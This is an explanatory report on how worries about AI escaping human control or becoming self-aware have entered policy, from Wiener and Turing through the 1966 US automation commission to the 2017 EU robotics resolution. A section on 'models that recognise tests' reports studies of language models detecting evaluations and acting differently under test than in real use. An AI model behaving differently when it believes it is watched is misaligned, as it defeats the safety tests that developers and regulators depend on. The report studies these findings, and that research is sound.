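# Public concern about loss of human control and machine self-awareness in AI policy debates

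## What the concerns are and how they enter policy

Since the 1940s, when the first electronic computers were built, the public has worried that machines are developing faster than human responsibility for them, and that they could escape human control or become aware of themselves. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all wrote about the danger to human control. Governments have since responded with resolutions, summits, safety frameworks and a few binding laws, and in September 2026 these worries caused alarm in the US Congress.

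People who worry about loss of human control and machine self-awareness often treat them as one concern. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the first version of China's framework, from September 2024, covered the extreme scenario of AI "developing self-awareness beyond human control". That phrase combines the claim that a system has acquired some view of itself with the claim that people can no longer direct it. Either could be true without the other, and a government that feared only one would need different rules.

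### Responsibility and control

The worry about pace is mostly that companies release AI systems before courts, regulators and insurers have settled who must answer for what the systems do. Suppose that an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools, orders the wrong parts and a factory stands idle for a week. The developer, the firm that deployed the agent and the employee who typed the instruction can each blame the others. Any of them could have switched the agent off, so nobody has lost control, but there is no settled answer about who pays.

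*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists liability for AI agents among the unsolved problems for policymakers. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 started this series of reports, and more than 100 experts guided the second edition. Bengio and colleagues also explain why law tends to lag, using what they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed to serious harm.

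Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has almost the same condition, "no clear path to regaining control". This rules out ordinary malfunctions, such as a chatbot insulting a customer, because the operator can take the system offline within a minute.

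Bengio and colleagues argue that the severe scenarios can happen only if a system can undermine oversight and tends to do so, and someone deploys it where it has enough access and permissions to do damage. They set aside a slower, "passive" version, in which people lose control by handing too many decisions to AI, without any system resisting them.

Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some find human extinction a plausible outcome, which would make loss of control an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Tests of present systems can narrow the disagreement but can't resolve it, because much of it is about what future systems will be able to do and how they will tend to behave.

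Many of the scenarios involve superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. People often imagine it arising through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control even when AI is far less capable than that. They criticize the literature for rarely explaining what control is, and define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a town has lost some control if it cannot get food because its automated ordering has failed, even if every program in the chain still obeys its operator.

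The definition starts from what people care about, but it is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a long time, and it is hard to see how a legislator would write a rule against something so general. This report uses the narrower definition, which concerns directing, correcting and shutting down a system and is easier to turn into a legal duty.

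### Awareness is a separate matter

"Self-aware" is an especially vague word in the debate because in ordinary speech it can mean being clever, having feelings or having a will of one's own. Something can have one of these properties without the others.

| Term | Meaning | A case where it comes apart from another |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The ability to solve problems and reach goals across a range of tasks | A chess program can beat any grandmaster, and hardly anyone thinks it enjoys winning |
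| Autonomy | The ability to act without a person directing each step | A robot vacuum cleaner works alone for an hour and has very little intelligence |
| Self-awareness | A system's representation of itself as a distinct thing | A warehouse robot keeps track of its own position and battery, and few people suppose that it feels anything |
| Consciousness | Having subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be the system | A newborn baby very probably has experiences, long before it recognises itself in a mirror |
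| Sentience | The capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain | A creature that saw colours but felt neither pleasure nor pain would be conscious and not sentient |

Legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law, does not depend on the ability to feel pain. A legislature can grant or refuse it, and companies have it.

Software has already escaped its maker without being conscious. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had intended and clogged thousands of machines. Administrators removed it within days, so the episode was not a loss of control in the strict sense, but whether the program felt anything never mattered. A system can also pursue the wrong goal without having feelings. Bengio and colleagues describe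 an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

In the reverse case, an AI system has experiences but only sorts photographs on a computer with no network connection, and its owner can switch it off at any time. It would endanger nobody, but it would raise a hard moral question, especially about switching it off.

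The two concerns therefore need different remedies. Monitoring, limits on access and a working off switch all address control, but they don't settle the moral question raised by machine self-awareness. Likewise, a law denying AI personhood would not stop a program from copying itself.

The two concerns overlap in one way, because belief in machine consciousness could weaken human control of AI systems whether or not the belief is true. Bengio and colleagues note that people are forming stronger emotional attachments to these systems, and that some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons.

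### Models that recognise tests

Current AI models have self-knowledge in a narrow sense, which researchers call situational awareness. This is a system's ability to access and use information about itself, the processes that can modify it, or the context in which it is running. Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote that this definition and related ones concern only observable outputs and their effects, without any assumption about whether a system is conscious or sentient.

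The best-studied kind of situational awareness is evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. It reached the general press in October 2025, when *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported in *Fortune* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, often understood that it was being tested. Readers could easily take that headline to mean that a machine had become self-aware. The research behind such stories makes a more modest claim, but one that is more awkward for anyone interested in control.

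On 3 November 2026 the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison between a safety test of whether a model respects warnings and similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, a coding tool made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI drew on the comparison a month later in *How we measure alignment* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), six models wrote in their reasoning that they were facing a test. They did so in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases and, mistakenly, in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones.

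Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that a model behaves well under examination and worse afterwards. The result seems to depend a lot on what a model thought the test was about. Models respected the warning 61.3 percent of the time when their reasoning named the right purpose, but 22.8 percent of the time when they thought the test was about resisting planted malicious instructions, presumably because the warning then looked like one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched test and real cases only roughly and covered only six models, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

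*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether models can tell tests from real use. It asked 12 models closed questions about the origin of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is, in effect, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. Models also represent the distinction internally, whether or not they state it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the internal activity of six models, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale.

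A model's ability to tell tests from real use reveals very little about whether it has experiences. Spam filters also sort texts into two categories, and Li and colleagues found that their models relied partly on style: which model had written a real-use transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings. A conscious system would presumably learn to recognise tests, but so would an unconscious one trained on enough text about them, so the ability is poor evidence for either. Some philosophers tie consciousness to a mind's representation of its own states, and they might give more weight to self-monitoring in AI, but recognising a test mainly requires knowing something about one's surroundings.

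The finding matters for control because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's own figures for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. An automated judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the results from Hsu and Arnesen show that the direction can be surprising, and without knowing it a regulator cannot tell whether a safety test makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

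### "Industrial revolution" as an argument

People have talked of a new industrial revolution throughout the history of these worries, but they use the idea to argue for different things. Wiener used it in the 1940s to warn about the effects on workers. Others use it to promise growth or to claim that the old rules no longer fit.

Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, which gathers political and business leaders at Davos each year, popularized the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" in January 2016. In the article *The 4th Industrial Revolution* (2016), Schwab wrote that the coming transformation would be "unlike anything humankind has experienced before". Schwab also argued there that policymaking had developed when officials had time to study an issue before regulating it, and that this was no longer feasible. Schwab nevertheless assumed that people could control the new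 technologies, which those who fear loss of control doubt. The World Economic Forum's *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), which announced Schwab's book on the subject, described the revolution as "within the control of all of us", provided that people collaborate, and quoted Schwab calling the technologies "first and foremost tools".

The White House used the phrase differently in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which promised "An industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once." The promised industrial revolution consisted of new materials, chemicals, drugs and sources of energy. Industry took up this promise of growth. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Chevron's chief executive Mike Wirth placed AI in a line of American triumphs that began with steel and energy. The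 plan also presents workers as beneficiaries, and GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* notes the plan's commitment to a "worker-first AI agenda".

In *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Andrews describes the plan, released on 23 July 2025, as focusing heavily on breaking down barriers to innovation, including another attempt to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. Schwab and the White House both regard the technology as revolutionary, but if existing rules belong to an earlier age, a government can either write new ones or remove the old ones. When the White House called the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose", it meant losing to foreign competitors, not losing control of AI.

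### How a worry becomes policy

Most public worries never become policy. In an influential account from the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that an issue advances when people have come to see some condition as a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable at the same time.

A focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda, can bring these together. In the classic American example, news in 1962 that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, revived a drug bill that had stalled in Congress, and it became law within months. Its best-known provision required manufacturers to prove that their medicines work, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe. A focusing event advances whatever proposal is ready, which may not closely match the problem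 the event exposed.

A laboratory finding about AI can become a focusing event without anyone being injured, once a newspaper has turned it into a story about a machine that knows or wants something. This gives unusual influence to whoever first describes the finding in plain language, and it makes loose words such as "self-aware" harmful.

Expert warnings, campaigns and elections sustain public concern between events. Warnings give the concern authority, though legislators who disagree can usually find experts who support their view. Campaigns draft demands and collect signatures. Elections matter when candidates think a position on AI will win or lose them votes, which they usually judge from polls.

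*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling method and timing. It also found large differences between countries, with people in China and India often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. A campaigner's claim that "the public" fears self-aware machines may therefore rest on how one question was worded in one country.

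The same questions therefore apply to every case, from the American automation debate of the 1950s and 1960s to the bills of 2026. Who was worried, and did they speak for voters, a profession or an industry? Were they worried about responsibility, control or awareness? Was their evidence an accident, an experiment, a forecast or an analogy? What changed? A declaration is not legally binding, a bill may never reach a vote, and a framework may be a technical document without the force of law, as China's is. Even a statute that follows an alarm may have little to do with it, since its sponsors may have drafted it years earlier for another purpose.

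## Automation and the "second industrial revolution", 1948–1966

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, which meant predicting where an aeroplane would be when the shell arrived. This work led him to develop cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off accordingly. Wiener saw that a computer could use the same principle to run a factory.

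In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) compared the effect of automation on workers to that of the first industrial revolution. The first revolution had devalued the human arm, because no American labourer with a pick and shovel could live on wages low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the human brain, at least in its simpler and more routine decisions. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints the passage, in which Wiener also noted that skilled carpenters and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first revolution. He expected skilled scientists and administrators to survive the second, but feared that the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy.

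Wiener's comparison between the two industrial revolutions is about price. A machine can ruin a bookkeeper's livelihood without being as clever as the bookkeeper, as long as it does enough of the bookkeeping more cheaply. This claim is much weaker than the claim that machines can think, and it was much easier to defend in 1948. But the first industrial revolution eventually created more jobs than it destroyed, and the comparison doesn't rule out the same happening again. Wiener presumably worried that machines would now also take the routine mental work that people could turn to when demand for their physical labour fell. He wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the machine "plays no favorites" between manual and white-collar labour.

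In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. A large corporation had asked Wiener whether it should start making servo-mechanisms, devices that control a machine by measuring what it is doing. In the letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he described what he would have advised. A small, cheap, fast computer would take readings from photocells and thermometers and turn shafts in response, while sensors reported the shafts' positions back to it. Wiener had no doubt that this would lead to "the factory without employees", such as an automatic car assembly line. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers into the armed forces.

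Wiener turned the company down, but he knew that others would soon have the same idea. He offered Reuther two options and promised to support either. The union could help produce the machines and secure the profits for an organization that served labour, or it could try to suppress the idea. The two men kept corresponding until 1952, according to SNAC's archive record *Norbert Wiener papers, 1949-1952*.

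In the letter, the automatic factory would do exactly what its owners wanted, and the harm would come from who those owners were and how they valued workers. Wiener made the same point in a 1949 essay for the *New York Times* that was not published at the time. In the lines BeyondTHC reproduces, he predicted "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories adopted the new machines and kept valuing people as they already did. Managers were also paying attention to him by then. *Time*'s Science column called him a prophet to hard-headed businessmen and reported on a management society's dinner in his honour.

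### Wiener and Samuel on control

By the end of the 1950s, Wiener was also worried about control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. Many people inferred from this that they could always intervene in a machine's operation. Wiener replied that a machine can act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished the task, when even good criticism is useless.

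Wiener compared the problem of knowing when to switch off a machine to locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system. Patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand up because they lack information about where their limbs are. Similarly, a machine's operators may have a working off switch and not know that it is time to use it. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouses with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier.

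Wiener worried more about military uses of learning machines. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games with some formal rule for who wins. If the rule left out something the country cared about, the machine might win under that rule while sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

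His main evidence that machines can surpass their makers was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. As Burck (1964) explains in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, a game of checkers offers about 10<sup>40</sup> choices, far too many to search, so the program looked a few moves ahead and evaluated the positions it reached. It learned both by storing past positions with their outcomes and by improving how it evaluated new ones.

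The second kind of learning, in which the program changes how it scores positions, matters more here. Suppose a program scores a position as 3 × (its lead in pieces) + 1 × (its lead in available moves). Samuel chooses what gets counted. After many games, the program changes the 3 and the 1 to whatever values best fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines were clearly better than the person who had programmed them, and concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

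Samuel answered in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that people have not put in. Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. To think otherwise, Samuel argued, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

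Most of Samuel's argument can be true without undermining Wiener's warning. In Wiener's bottle factory, the goal is entirely the owner's, as Samuel required, but the owner still goes bankrupt. The warning requires only that people state their purposes badly and notice too late, which can happen even if the machine has no will. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions help explain how this happens. The owner wants profit but asks for bottles, and the machine derives its subsidiary intentions from that request.

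Samuel's objections to other parts of Wiener's article are stronger. Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters, and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. That argument seems to require a machine with wants of its own, which a checkers program doesn't have. Losing to the program was also not a loss of control in the strict sense, because Samuel could stop it or reset its weights whenever he liked, so the loss is weak evidence that machines can escape their makers.

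The two men also meant different things by putting something into a machine. Samuel put in everything in the sense that he supplied the whole procedure for adjusting the weights, but he needed the program to find the weights because he did not know them in advance. The researchers who trained the coin-collecting agent likewise supplied the whole procedure and still got a goal they did not intend.

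Burck also reports Samuel's prediction that machines would one day rewrite their own rules and design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. Samuel argued that people would need to understand more than before to do this, so their control would grow along with the machines' abilities. The one apparent exception was a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

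Wiener and Samuel disagreed mainly about whether people would understand machines in time. Wiener thought they probably could understand any machine eventually, but not soon enough. Samuel assumed that understanding had to come first. His own checkers program is a difficult case for that assumption, because it improved faster than his grasp of the game did. He attributed its victories to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. That is a good reason not to call the program wise, but speed was also Wiener's main worry.

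Neither man gave up his view, though Wiener's tone moved somewhat closer to Samuel's. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview from February 1964, the month before he died, Wiener said that the danger was intellectual laziness and the worship of gadgets. He said that if people let machines outsmart them, it would be suicide rather than murder, and that machines would declare war only if people built a system that allowed it. He still insisted that anyone using a computer for war planning must check that the criterion for victory was what they really wanted.

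In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that people who followed him blamed computers for human failings. Samuel could by then point to twenty years without a catastrophe, but apart from some military systems, the machines of those years had little power to act irrevocably without people, so the conditions Wiener warned about had seldom arisen.

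### Machine minds in Britain

In Britain the dispute was more about whether a machine could have a mind than about jobs or runaway factories. The press had called the new computers "electronic brains" since 1946. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), a history of BBC radio talks on the subject, shows that many of the scientists who went on air tried to discourage the phrase. The mathematician Douglas Hartree objected to it because the programmer had to work out every possible course of action in advance. In 1951 he told listeners that the machine carried out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Samuel would make a similar argument nine years later.

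The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made the best-known case against machine minds in *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949. He said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and "not only write it but know that it had written it". He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. A machine might signal such feelings artificially, but he thought that was an easy trick.

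Jefferson's standard contained several requirements. Knowing that one has written a sonnet is a kind of self-awareness, and a computer can meet a weak version of this requirement by keeping a record of its output. Grieving over a blown valve would require sentience. Because Jefferson required feeling but had already classed its outward signs as a contrivance, no performance could meet his standard.

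Alan Turing, then working on the computer at Manchester, gave *The Times* a flippant reply within days. He saw no reason to draw the line at sonnets, though he admitted that another machine might be the best judge of a machine's sonnet. His serious reply was *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He did this partly because defining "think" by ordinary usage would mean answering the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd.

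Turing replied to Jefferson that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people don't apply this standard to each other and politely assume that everyone else thinks. Turing then imagined an oral examination in which a machine defended its choice of words in a sonnet, line by line, and doubted that Jefferson would still call that an easy contrivance.

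Turing's reply works against anyone who says that machines certainly do not think, but it is a weaker reason to believe that they feel. People can judge one another by more than conversation, since they share the same kind of body and nervous system, and a surgeon could fairly insist on this. Turing claimed only that one could answer his question without first solving the mystery of consciousness.

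Turing also disagreed with Hartree about whether machines could surprise people. In the same paper, he wrote that machines often surprised him and that someone who taught a learning machine would usually know very little about what was going on inside it. Ten years later, Wiener made the same point about Samuel's program, but with alarm.

Turing discussed machines taking control in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme in Manchester. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and said they would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters have destroyed their machines for fear of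 this. Turing also expected strong opposition from intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs.

In another broadcast, in May 1951, Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at the right moments, but he thought that the species would still feel greatly humbled. He supported these forecasts only with argument, and no British law followed from them. Unlike Jefferson, however, he had connected machine minds with loss of control.

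### What the American public thought

Burck sorted the American fears of 1964 into three groups. The first was that computers would cause so much unemployment that it would require massive government intervention. The second was that they would become so intelligent that most people would be left in a humiliating position. The third was that people would hand over moral and social decisions because the machine's answers looked so neat. Burck was describing what he heard and read, and had no figures on how many people held each fear.

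In 1963 interviewers presented a national sample of about 3,000 American adults with a list of statements about computers. Robert S. Lee, a researcher at IBM, did not publish his analysis of the answers until 1970, as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. He used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together and treats each group as signs of one underlying attitude.

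Lee found two attitudes toward computers. The first was that computers are useful tools that help science, industry and the space programme. The second was that they are awesome thinking machines, which can think as people do, may be smarter than people, and are strange and a little frightening. A person's position on one barely predicted their position on the other, so someone could be delighted that computers guided rockets and also find them uncanny. People with less education tended to score higher on the second attitude.

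Lee's separation of two attitudes is more useful than a count of supporters and opponents. A single question about whether computers are good or bad would have mixed the two, and a politician who read the answers might have concluded that enthusiasts had no fears. Lee's second attitude also combines beliefs about intelligence with unease, though a person can believe that a machine thinks without minding. The statements were IBM's, and a different list might have produced different groupings. Even so, Lee had shown that the fear of thinking machines was not simply hostility to computers, which matters for the modern polls discussed later.

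Some experts thought the public was afraid of the wrong thing. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. Neisser was concerned that they did not grow, had no emotional basis, and pursued a single goal where a person would weigh many. In *Science*, David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler warned that military computers might react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to judge. Burck objected that such warnings were based on supposition rather than experience, and that a company which surrendered its judgement to a machine would soon lose to smarter competitors. That answer may be adequate for companies, but market competition does not correct a missile system.

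### The Triple Revolution and the commission

Politicians cared mostly about jobs. Unemployment had passed 7 percent in the recession of 1961 and still averaged 5.7 percent in 1963. President Kennedy had said that full employment in an age of automation was the great domestic challenge of the decade, and Congress had passed a law in 1962 to retrain displaced workers. In the preface to a book finished in 1963, Wiener wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". Infostory's *The Challenge of Automation, 1965* (2017) describes a *Newsweek* cover story that reported 5,000 fewer elevator operators in New York City than in 1960.

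In March 1964 a group calling itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signers argued that cybernation would give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less labour. Most Americans relied on jobs for the money to buy goods, so an economy that produced without workers would also run short of customers. They concluded that the government should guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, and they proposed public works, housing and a large expansion of education for the transition.

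According to the conservative journal *Modern Age*, the 34 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, and more than 500 newspapers and magazines covered the memorandum within a year. Another signer, the writer Michael Harrington, gave some of the evidence in *Statues of Daedalus* (1965). Output per hour of work grew by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.6 percent a year from 1960 to 1963. In 1964 ten men could make as many car engine blocks as 400 had made in 1954.

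The striking engine block example comes from one process in one industry. The 3.6 percent is also less alarming than it looks, because 1960 to 1963 covers a recession and the recovery from it. Output per hour usually rises quickly in a recovery as firms put underused staff back to work. Free-market economists rejected the whole argument. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* calls technological unemployment a spectre that keeps returning "despite all manner of refutation", and Burck dismissed the signers as an offbeat group.

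The memorandum probably gave the federal inquiry that followed a larger audience, but it did not cause the inquiry. Kennedy had already promised a commission on automation in July 1963, during a dispute about how many men a railway needed on its trains. In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress and asked it to study the effects of technical change on employment. Its members included Reuther, to whom Wiener had written fifteen years earlier, IBM's chairman Thomas Watson Jr., the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Robert Solow.

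*Technology and the American Economy*, the commission's February 1966 report, found that technical change had sped up, but not enough to break with the past. Output per hour had grown by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947. At that rate it doubles in about 22 years, compared with 35 years at the earlier rate of 2 percent. The commission concluded that technology eliminated particular jobs but not work as such. Technology largely determined which people and places lost jobs, while total unemployment depended mainly on how much the country was buying.

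If each worker produces 3 percent more every year and the workforce grows by 1.5 percent, sales must grow by about 4.5 percent to keep everyone employed. Growth had been too slow for this in the late 1950s, and the commission recommended that the government cut taxes or spend more whenever growth fell short. Reuther and the other union leaders on the commission signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

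The commission firmly rejected the Triple Revolution group's forecast, but it proposed surprisingly similar measures for people left behind by economic growth. Congress adopted few of the commission's proposals, and mostly late.

| What the commission recommended in 1966 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Public-service jobs for people who could not find work, starting with 500,000 | Congress funded smaller, temporary programmes from 1971 |
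| A minimum income for every family | The Senate blocked President Nixon's version; in 1972 Congress guaranteed a minimum to poor people who were old, blind or disabled |
| Two years of free public education after high school | Congress never made this a national entitlement |
| A nationwide computer system for matching workers to jobs | The Labor Department set up local job banks, starting with Baltimore in 1968 |

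The commission deserves only part of the credit even for these, since poverty campaigners and the recession of 1970 also helped bring them about. Congress had asked the commission about jobs, and none of its main recommendations dealt with the question in Wiener's 1960 article of whether people could correct a fast machine in time.

By the time the commission reported, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent, and it reached 3.5 percent in 1969. A large tax cut in 1964 had raised spending, and from 1965 the Vietnam War increased military orders and took young men out of the labour market. Unemployment fell while automation continued, which was good evidence for the commission's view that demand set the level of unemployment. The fall also removed the political reason for acting on the report, and Congress turned to inflation and the war.

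The crisis Wiener had forecast within ten to twenty years did not happen, partly because the factory without employees had not arrived. Samuel pointed out in 1981 that nearly everyone in the early 1950s had underestimated how much even menial factory work depends on vision, which machines could not yet match. He also thought Wiener's assessment of how the automatic factory would affect society was still valid.

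## The European Parliament's robotics resolution of 2017

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on who pays when a robot causes damage also addressed jobs, human control and machine self-awareness. The American commission of 1966 had studied jobs but not whether people could control machines. Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, wrote the first draft for the Legal Affairs Committee in May 2016. The committee approved an amended version in January 2017, with 17 of the 21 members present in favour, according to Genethique's *European Parliament*. The full Parliament amended it again and adopted it on 16 February.

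The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) was adopted as a resolution, not a law. Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. The Commission may refuse but must give its reasons, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017).

Delvaux worried mainly about the pace of technological development and about responsibility. "We see that technology is developing very fast," she said in L24's *Seminar on robotics*, shortly before the vote. The evidence in the resolution is mostly commercial. Robot sales grew by an average of 17 percent a year from 2010 to 2014, and by 29 percent in 2014, while annual patent filings tripled in a decade. These figures don't show that robots were becoming harder to control, and the recitals mention no accident.

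### What happened to three recitals

Three recitals in the *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016) deal with the industrial revolution, human control and self-awareness. Recitals are the "whereas" clauses that open a resolution and give the reasons for it. The requests follow in numbered paragraphs.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017, and adopted text, February 2017 |
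|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | AI seems "poised to unleash a new industrial revolution", and the legislature must consider "all its implications" | The revolution stays, but the legislature must consider "its legal and ethical implications and effects, without stifling innovation" |
| Control | Within a few decades AI could surpass human intellect and challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" | In the long term, "AI could surpass human intellectual capacity" |
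| Self-awareness | Asimov's laws are for designers, producers and operators until robots "become or are made self-aware" | The laws are for the same people, "including robots assigned with built-in autonomy and self-learning" |

The committee made all these changes, since Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) already has the final wording. The European Parliament's minutes of the February sitting, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list 27 roll-call votes on parts of the resolution, none of them on these three recitals.

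The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) includes five changes proposed in committee to the first recital, which explains why lawmakers should act now. Eleftherios Synadinos of Greece wanted to call the revolution "technological". Three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Matthijs van Miltenburg and the future Estonian prime minister Kaja Kallas, wanted to replace the mention of a revolution with a sentence about the falling marginal cost of goods and services. The final version takes "legal and ethical" from Jean-Marie Cavada, "effects" from Daniel Buda, and Angel Dzhambazki's request that lawmakers not put "a full stop to innovation", which the committee softened.

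In the draft, Delvaux responded to the prospect of a new industrial revolution by asking member states to seriously consider a general basic income. She also suggested that companies might report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could tax that contribution. The committee's report still contained a recital about taxing the work of robots, but the adopted text does not. After the vote, Delvaux complained in Insurance Journal (2017) that lawmakers had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market". Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* quotes her blaming a "coalition of the right".

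Wiener had used the comparison with the industrial revolution to warn about wages. Parliament kept the comparison but cut most of the warning. The adopted text still mentions the concentration of wealth and asks the Commission to monitor job trends. Concern for innovation extended beyond the right. Greens/EFA's *Robots and artificial intelligence*, a statement from the day of the vote, also stresses that innovation should not be stifled.

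The recital on control changed the most. The draft also said that losing control might affect humanity's capacity "to ensure the survival of the species". The legal point was that human control is itself a reason to legislate. This fits awkwardly into a text on civil liability, which mostly settles who pays after harm is done, because compensation cannot remedy extinction. That may be why members objected, but they gave no written reasons for their amendments.

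Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg proposed deleting the recital. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed cutting everything after the statement that AI could surpass human intellect. Delvaux herself wanted to replace "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective" but keep the warning of danger. The committee in effect combined Voss's cut with Delvaux's longer timescale. The resulting text mentions no consequence of AI surpassing human intellect, so a reader can't tell whether the prediction is a hope or a fear.

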